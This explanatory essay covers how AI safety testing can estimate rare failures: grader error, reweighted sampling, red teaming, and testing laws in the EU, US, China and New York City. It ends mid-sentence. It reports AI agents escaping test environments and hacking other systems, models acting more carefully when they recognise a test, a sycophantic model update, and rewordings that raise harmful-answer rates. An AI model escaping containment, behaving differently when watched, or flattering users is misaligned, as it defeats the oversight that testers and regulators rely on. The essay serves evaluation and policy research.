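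Developers often leave out the figures readers need to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several companies and found that the companies counted different things. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Neither count should be used as n in the formula.

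### Grader error

Nobody can read 30 million replies, so developers use automated graders, whose mistakes can easily outnumber the failures they are looking for. Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 is dangerous. A grader catches 90% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the harmless ones. Among 10 million replies:

- 100 are dangerous, and the grader flags 90 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the grader flags about 1,000 of them.

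Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. A developer who counted every flag as a dangerous reply would report 11 dangerous replies per 100,000 instead of 1.

Catching every dangerous reply would barely help, because still only 9% of the grader's flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a similar example from medicine, for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Every positive result is correct if the test never gives a false alarm, but only 4.9% are correct if it gives a false alarm for 1 in 13,000 healthy people.

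Subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms from the total works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate were 0.9 in 10,000, the grader would produce 990 flags, and the subtraction would give an estimate of −10 dangerous replies. Having people read all 1,090 flagged replies works better, and that is a manageable number. They would still miss the 10 dangerous replies that the grader didn't flag.

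Grader error also affects how to read OpenAI's forecasts. After release, the grader flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as disallowed extremist content. Its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that, or it would have flagged more replies, but readers can't tell from the total how many flags were correct. Because OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, a forecast could match the outcome even if most flags in both periods were false alarms. OpenAI had validated its graders but says they may be imperfect. For rare behaviours, it would help to publish how many flags a human reader confirmed.

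Williams and colleagues, searching for new kinds of misbehaviour, cautiously assumed that their audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 replies, the audit could therefore rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the 3/n rule alone would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

### Oversampling and reweighting

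Testers can reduce the number of tests they need by concentrating on the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for having done so:

overall failure rate = sum over groups of (group's share of conversations × failure rate in the group)

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million replies, and only in conversations about poisons, which account for 1 in 1,000 replies. Within those conversations, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, rather than the 30 million needed if testers sampled from all conversations.

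The entire saving assumes that the failure never happens in other conversations. If it might, testers still need about 30 million tests for those conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future replays, but warn that it would not help with dangers that arise only from capabilities the previous model lacked.

Researchers can also sample many replies to the same prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and give a harmful answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

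Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so the researchers made altered versions of each model that misbehaved more readily. They sampled answers from an altered version and gave each harmful one a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1 / number of answers) × sum over harmful answers of (original model's chance of writing the answer / altered model's chance of writing it)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000.

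The formula works only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, and in practice it must produce each kind often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original model fails in one way once in a million replies and in another way nine times in a million. If the altered model almost never fails in the second way, the testers will probably estimate a rate of 1 in a million instead of the true 10 in a million, and they won't be able to detect the error from their results.

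Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to reduce this problem by training the altered model to make failures more likely while keeping it close to the original. They estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates were still rough. In tests on GPT-2 with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The researchers also tested the method on events whose probability they could establish independently, and the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. The method is promising but still far from measuring how often a frontier agent will delete a database.

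Both methods require access to a model's weights and estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. That risk can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Testers therefore need a realistic sample of prompts as well as a precise estimate for each.

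*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model gives rare, extreme answers, using only the answers themselves. The method generates prompts by a fixed random procedure, keeps those with the worst results, searches for similar prompts and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold in each of three rounds, the estimated probability of a result that extreme is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 tests, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 produced extremely long answers. But real users don't write prompts this way, and the researchers say their figures are for comparing models, not for predicting rates in use.

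### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Another approach is to measure the most failure-prone prompts in a small test and estimate how much worse the worst prompt would be in a larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, found a fairly regular pattern:

failure rate of the worst of n prompts ≈ 10^(−k), where k = A × n^(−b)

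They estimated the constants A and b from the ten worst prompts in each test. In the following invented example, k shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | k | Failure rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 prompts provides the first two rows, because the tenth-worst prompt out of 1,000 approximates the worst out of 100. The other rows are forecasts. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures, but could expect a set of 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

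Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. However, the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

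Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would write one particular sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. A smaller experiment used full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases there, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts and that the pattern will continue. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, but a deployment could involve a million times as many prompts as a test. They also acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. The forecasts therefore seem most useful for ordinary conversations or attackers who repeat the same kinds of attack, and least useful for new kinds of attack.

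### What red teaming can show

Red teamers look for failures directly instead of sampling. A failure they can reproduce proves that the model can fail in that way, however many other tests it passes. But they choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will see them. Jones and colleagues point out that an automated search may even find failures too rare ever to come up in use. The same problem affects OpenAI's set of hard prompts, which predicted changes in real failure rates less well than OpenAI's replays did.

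Even comparing two models by how often attacks succeed can mislead. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons mix different goals, conditions, numbers of attempts or standards of success. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time, so the same model could score 1% if one company reports single attempts and 63% if another reports the best of 100. The researchers liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

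An audit that finds no serious weakness is harder to interpret than one that does. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that passing an audit would certify a system as robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any serious weakness that exists. Otherwise, passing shows only that this auditor didn't find one using this strategy.

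Kaur's solution is a positive control, meaning a model that the developer knows to be unsafe. If the red team can't break that model either, its failure to break the new one means little. The team should also attack a model known to be acceptably safe, because some teams "succeed" against almost anything. The following made-up figures show the effect of a single failed attempt when the chance that the model is unsafe was 50% beforehand:

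| Team breaks an unsafe model | Team breaks an acceptably safe model | Chance that the model is unsafe after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 10% |
| 90% of the time | 85% of the time | 40% |
| 20% of the time | 10% of the time | 47% |

Attempts by a discriminating team can therefore be very informative. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt by the first team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. An attempt here is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. The control can also make a team look better than it is, because a new model that recognises the test may behave more carefully than it would with a real attacker.

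Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their testers break them. Publishing that figure would take little effort and would make failed searches much more informative.

### Skill, time and background

Red-teaming exercises differ greatly in who takes part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier studies by type of tester, from crowdworkers and members of the public to subject specialists and professional red teamers. Some of those studies involved fewer than 100 people and others at least 1,000. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new safeguard, and most of them had tried to defeat a model's safeguards before. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, and more than half of them had less than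 a year's experience of it.

These descriptions don't show how much experience improves the results. To measure that, researchers would need to give beginners and experts the same system, amount of time and definition of success.

The effects of persistence are clearer, at least for automated testing. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, repeating the same requests revealed many more failures, and the safety ranking of two models reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. Jones and colleagues compared two models as automated red teamers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more effective prompts than the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in at least one case ten times as many prompts from Haiku would have found a worse failure for the same money. Skill and time can partly replace each other, so a report on a failed search should state how skilled the testers were and how long they searched.

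Testers' backgrounds affect what they count as a failure. *STAR* (2024) cites research which found that people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, and that race, gender and region influenced their judgements of offensive content. In earlier studies, most red teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and most attacks were in English. If only three of twenty testers recognise a reply as a slur against their group, a majority vote will record no failure. When testers judge instructions for making a weapon, however, their knowledge of chemistry probably matters more.

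### When to test adversarially

Adversarial testing is most clearly needed when people have a reason to misuse the system. Fraudsters look for prompts that work, so past conversations are a poor guide to how often they will succeed. Suppose a failure happens 100 times a day, and then someone publishes an online guide to causing it. If 10,000 people a day follow the guide and it works half the time, the number of failures rises to about 5,000 a day, although the model hasn't changed. Before release, it is more useful to know how much skill and time an attacker would need than the failure rate among ordinary users.

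Severe or irreversible harm is another reason for adversarial testing, even when nobody intends the harm. An agent that accidentally deletes a company's records can do as much damage as one that an attacker has taken over. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator would need 915 tests without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one half as high. The number rises to about 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and to over 900,000 for 1 in 100,000. For even rarer failures, it makes more sense to pay skilled people to look for them, and to limit what the system can do in case they miss one.

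A developer should also commission attacks on any safeguard that its case for release depends on, if people are likely to try to defeat it. In ordinary conversations, a weak filter and a strong one may both let through almost nothing harmful, so replaying those conversations won't reveal which is stronger. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it should also let the testers modify the model.

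Adversarial testing is less useful for estimating harm to people who aren't trying to make the system fail. A red team could almost certainly get the invented chatbot to approve of stopping a prescribed drug, but the developer still wouldn't know whether patients get this answer 2% of the time or 0.02%. The team could help by finding the kinds of question that lead to wrong approvals, such as those from patients who already sound determined to stop. The developer could then count how often such questions occur in past conversations and test the new model's answers to them.

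## What the law requires before and after release

Skilled attackers are expensive and searching takes time, so whether a developer pays for adversarial testing depends partly on the law. As of December 2026, the duties differ widely:

| Rules | Who must test | Harms | When | Who checks | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general models | Developers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and others the developer identifies | Before release, after major changes, and every six months for a company's best models | Outside evaluators, the EU's AI Office | The developer must reduce the risk before release |
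| EU, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | Developers | Health, safety, basic rights | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the developer | The developer may not sell the system |
| EU, very large platforms | Platforms and search engines | Illegal content, elections, public health, well-being and others | Yearly, and before major new features | Outside auditors, the European Commission | The platform must reduce the risk |
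| US executive order | Nobody (voluntary) | Hacking | Up to 30 days before a limited release | National Security Agency | No set consequence |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Mainly catastrophes | With each new model in California; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | State officials | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
| New York City | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Gaps by race and sex | Yearly | A hired auditor, the city | Nothing under this law |
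| China | Providers of public chatbots and similar services | Banned content, discrimination and others | Before launch | The internet regulator | No launch |

### The most capable models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest testing duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models behind products such as ChatGPT. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce the risks. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups led by independent experts. Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, but companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

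Signatories agree to run light tests throughout a model's development, at points they define in advance, such as a certain amount of training. Before release, they carry out a full assessment:

1. They list the systemic risks.
2. They analyse each one, using tests of the model and other evidence, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. They decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If not, they add safeguards and start again.

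A signatory may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it decides what counts as acceptable. For each of the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and explain why the way it uses them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". OpenAI's replays badly underestimated some behaviours, so a signatory relying on them would need a large margin.

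The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, does not approve them in advance. The company sends the office its report by the day of release. It can send the report up to 15 working days later if the office accepts that it is acting in good faith and has a shorter version in the meantime. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale.

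The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can show an official what the test looks like, but they are too few to check the score. If a grader mislabelled one reply in ten, five samples would contain no mistakes 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would have to do so to find errors like this.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company can't find anyone qualified. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most tests and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal calculations and to a version with few safeguards. This is far more than independent researchers usually get.

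The Code requires tests to have "external validity", meaning their results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. It doesn't have to compare its earlier test results with what happened after release, so a test could apparently meet the standard even if nobody has measured its predictive validity.

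### When a developer must test again

A signatory must update its report if something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training that changes the model's behaviour, new tools, new uses, a serious incident, and evidence that the original test results do not hold in real use. If the signatory itself is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

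Even without such an event, the company must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one is due within a month, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed. It must also review its whole approach to safety at least every 12 months.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These periods start when the company learns of the model's involvement. A company may never learn that a user fell ill after following its chatbot's advice, so short deadlines help most with harms that are easy to notice.

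It is unclear whether these rules would have required a new risk assessment for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Further training had changed the model's behaviour, which is one of the Code's examples of a change that can require one. But the company must reassess only if the change undermines its reasons for considering the systemic risks acceptable. A company that had never listed sycophancy as a systemic risk would have had no such reasons to reconsider.

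### The dispute over research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

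The plain wording of the exemption supports the lawyers' reading. However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is clearly operating outside the laboratory, even if nobody intended a real-world test. Signatories of the Code have also accepted that they should assess risks during development, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act.

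The exemption probably has little effect on whether developers must test, because a company that has to report its test results by the day of release must have run the tests earlier. It is harder to say whether the Commission can punish a company for harm that happens during a test, or for internally running a dangerous model that it never sells.

### High-risk systems and very large platforms

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Developers must test these systems before sale against measures set in advance, and in most cases can certify compliance themselves.

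These rules were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for compliance weren't ready.

Systems already on the market by the new date escape the rules unless the developer substantially modifies them later. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the required tests, while an identical tool launched a month later would need them. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

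From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, the ban extends to systems without reasonable safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images. The developer of an ordinary image generator can hardly know whether the ban applies without trying to make the system produce them, so it has a strong reason to do adversarial testing.

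The Digital Services Act comes closer to the Singapore delegates' concerns. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections, public debate, public health, children and people's well-being. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

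A platform therefore has to consider the social effects before it adds a chatbot or changes its recommender system. But the duty applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. An AI company doesn't automatically have the same duty just because its chatbot is popular.

### The United States

No federal law requires AI developers to test a general model before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing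 it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models, so a developer can decline to take part or can release a model that does badly. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Outsiders can't tell how the framework works in practice. The government finished it by the deadline, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it, and in mid-October Conner was still asking which models it covered.

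Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train a model to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. It is less clear why the government can't explain how it chooses trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

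Several states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

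California's law largely lets developers choose their own tests, but it requires them to publish commitments that others can hold them to. It defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The invented chatbot that makes 20 people ill each month would harm 240 people a year without meeting this definition.

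Congress is considering stricter rules but has not passed any. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

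### China and Australia

China's 2023 rules require a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to assess the service's security and register with the authorities before offering it to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors were to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and check that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. The risks covered included discrimination, privacy violations and content that the government bans for political reasons.

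A 90% pass mark can catch only common failures, because a service could give an unacceptable answer to one question in ten and still pass. The overall score also mixes safety with censorship, since insulting an ethnic group and discussing a forbidden political subject count equally as failures.

Australia's government proposed in 2024 to make developers of high-risk AI test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

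### Which social harms the laws reach

Signatories of the EU's Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions. It could include an AI-run propaganda campaign, but probably not a chatbot that flatters its users because they like it.

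Each company draws up its own list of other harms. The Code directs it to consider public mental health, discrimination, privacy, economic security, democracy and the concentration of power, among others. But a harm counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely.

A developer could argue that loneliness does not meet the first of these conditions, because weaker models can cause it too. The relationship-seeking chatbots in the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-70B, which was far from the most advanced model even then. A regulator could reply that newer models are better at holding people's attention and reach many more people. The Code lets the developer decide this question first, so some developers may never test for loneliness.

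The Code does list some collective effects, such as conflict and poor coordination between AI systems, as possible sources of systemic risk. Paliskara and colleagues found problems of this kind when many agents shared a clinic's calendar. But a developer can't easily test how its agents will behave alongside a competitor's unreleased ones, and the Code doesn't require companies to run such tests together. None of these laws clearly requires a test for the slow loss of variety in what people write.

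Even when a developer assesses a social harm, the Code lets it estimate the risk with a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. That is reasonable where the evidence is poor, since a precise figure could be misleading, but a rating of "moderate" is hard to prove wrong after release.

Governments have some good reasons to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. These harms could be enormous and irreversible, and testers can at least measure whether a model has the relevant abilities. If a law required every developer to forecast loneliness, companies might produce a lot of paperwork and few useful forecasts, because nobody has a validated test for it. Bias in hiring is much easier to test for, since researchers have measured it for decades, yet New York City's attempt to require yearly tests has gone badly.

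### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly bias audit of automated tools that play a large part in hiring or promotion. The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Unlike a paired audit, which changes only a name, this kind of audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes:

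impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Few employers have published the documents the law requires. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for them about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, uses no such tool or considers its tool exempt.

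Employers also have a reason to stay silent, because a published audit that shows a racial gap could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year and point out that a lawsuit or federal action could cost much more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants. Not all such software makes decisions that the law covers, but the gap is very large.

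Many of the published audits could not show whether the employer's tool was biased. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use "test data" instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. In some cases, auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so the results contained no information about the tool.

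For tools that give scores, auditors only had to report how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews the top 10% also needs to know who gets the highest scores, because a tool could put half of each group above the median and still give nearly all the top scores to one group.

The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group:

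lowest possible rate = known selections / (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest possible rate = (known selections + missing applicants) / (known applicants + missing applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, and the auditor doesn't know the race of another 50 applicants. The published impact ratio is 0.9, above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool had selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

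Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below four-fifths. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%. Many of the reassuring results were therefore much less certain than they looked, although this doesn't show that the tools were biased.

Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below four-fifths. Some of these low ratios could be due to chance, since an audit covers many groups and some are small. But the law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, or even to check whether chance explains it. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

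Yearly testing also did not always mean a new test each year. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 versions. Several employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one, so only people who had saved the old report could compare the two.

### How the city enforced the law

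The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations.

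All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review missed the employers that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city told the Comptroller it had seen no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because the department had hardly looked for violations. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, carries out these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

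The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to find out why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt say the city cited limited resources. Applicants rarely know how an employer uses a tool, so they have little basis for a complaint, and employers that publish nothing may still go unnoticed.

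This evidence comes from one city and one kind of audit, so it doesn't show that mandatory testing can't work. The published audits gave researchers information about hiring tools that they wouldn't otherwise have had. But Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

The EU's Code avoids some of New York's mistakes. Developers who sign it must send their full reports to a regulator, explain in advance which results would be unacceptable and hold back a model that fails. The AI Act's amendments may also help with missing data, since Orrick reports that they give more developers a legal basis for using sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. But signatories can still decide whether loneliness, discrimination or damage to democracy is a systemic risk of their model. New York's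 employers had similar freedom to decide whether the law applied to them, and they mostly stayed silent.

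## How often to test, and to what standard

New York City requires a bias audit every year, and the EU's Code requires an updated report on a company's best models at least every six months. Whether these intervals are short enough depends on how quickly a system's failure rate can change and how much harm builds up before the next test.

Besides the model itself, a company can change the model's standing instructions, its tools, the filters on its replies or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want the timing of each check to match how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major decisions after a release or an incident, and automatically monitor anything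 that can change from day to day.

### Intervals and triggers

A retest trigger is an event that makes a new test due. These are the main candidates:

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Almost any earlier result | Everything, before release |
| New instructions, filters or tools | How the same model behaves in the product | Recent conversations, replayed with the new settings |
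| A new group of users | What people ask for and how they react | The product, with people from that group |
| An incident or a wave of complaints | The belief that the list of harms was complete | The failure in question and others like it |
| A new technology elsewhere | What people can do with the model's help | Dangerous abilities |

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed an existing model, so a rule that covered only new models could have missed it. *Under the radar* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) warns that test results do not predict what will happen if somebody modifies a model. The last row matters because a model can become more dangerous without changing. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can write programs but is no use to a bioterrorist until better software for biological design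 is available.

Developers can also look for incidents that nobody reports to them. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and kept about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it. Some complaints rose sharply after a particular event on a platform. Others grew steadily, such as those about security breaches by AI agents and about grief when a company discontinued a companion chatbot. (Withdrawing a model can hurt people too.)

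This is a rough warning sign. The researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had flagged and found that 15 were not about AI harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more often American than the public, and a rise in posts may reflect a news story rather than a fault. But a sudden rise would be easy to detect and would be a reason to run a test.

Triggers only work if somebody, usually the developer, notices the event and decides that it matters. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. Testing at fixed intervals needs no such judgement, so it can catch changes that nobody noticed or reported. But a company that tests every January can release a harmful update in February and leave it untested until the following January. It makes sense to use both, as the EU's Code does.

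OpenAI's data support this. Williams and colleagues compared how much failure rates varied from week to week while one model was in use with how much they changed between models. For the median behaviour, the weekly variation was greater, but the largest changes came with new models. A developer who tested only at release would catch those changes but miss much of the weekly variation.

Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during these deployments. Some of the movement in the rates may therefore come from changes that a trigger would have caught, and some may be chance. The study used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs 12 times per 100,000 replies would appear about three times in a typical week, and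 its measured rate could easily double or halve even if the true rate stayed the same.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a day, and a change to its instructions doubles the rate of some failure from 10 to 20 per 100,000. To detect this, the developer compares a sample of replies from before the change with one from after it. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, each sample needs about:

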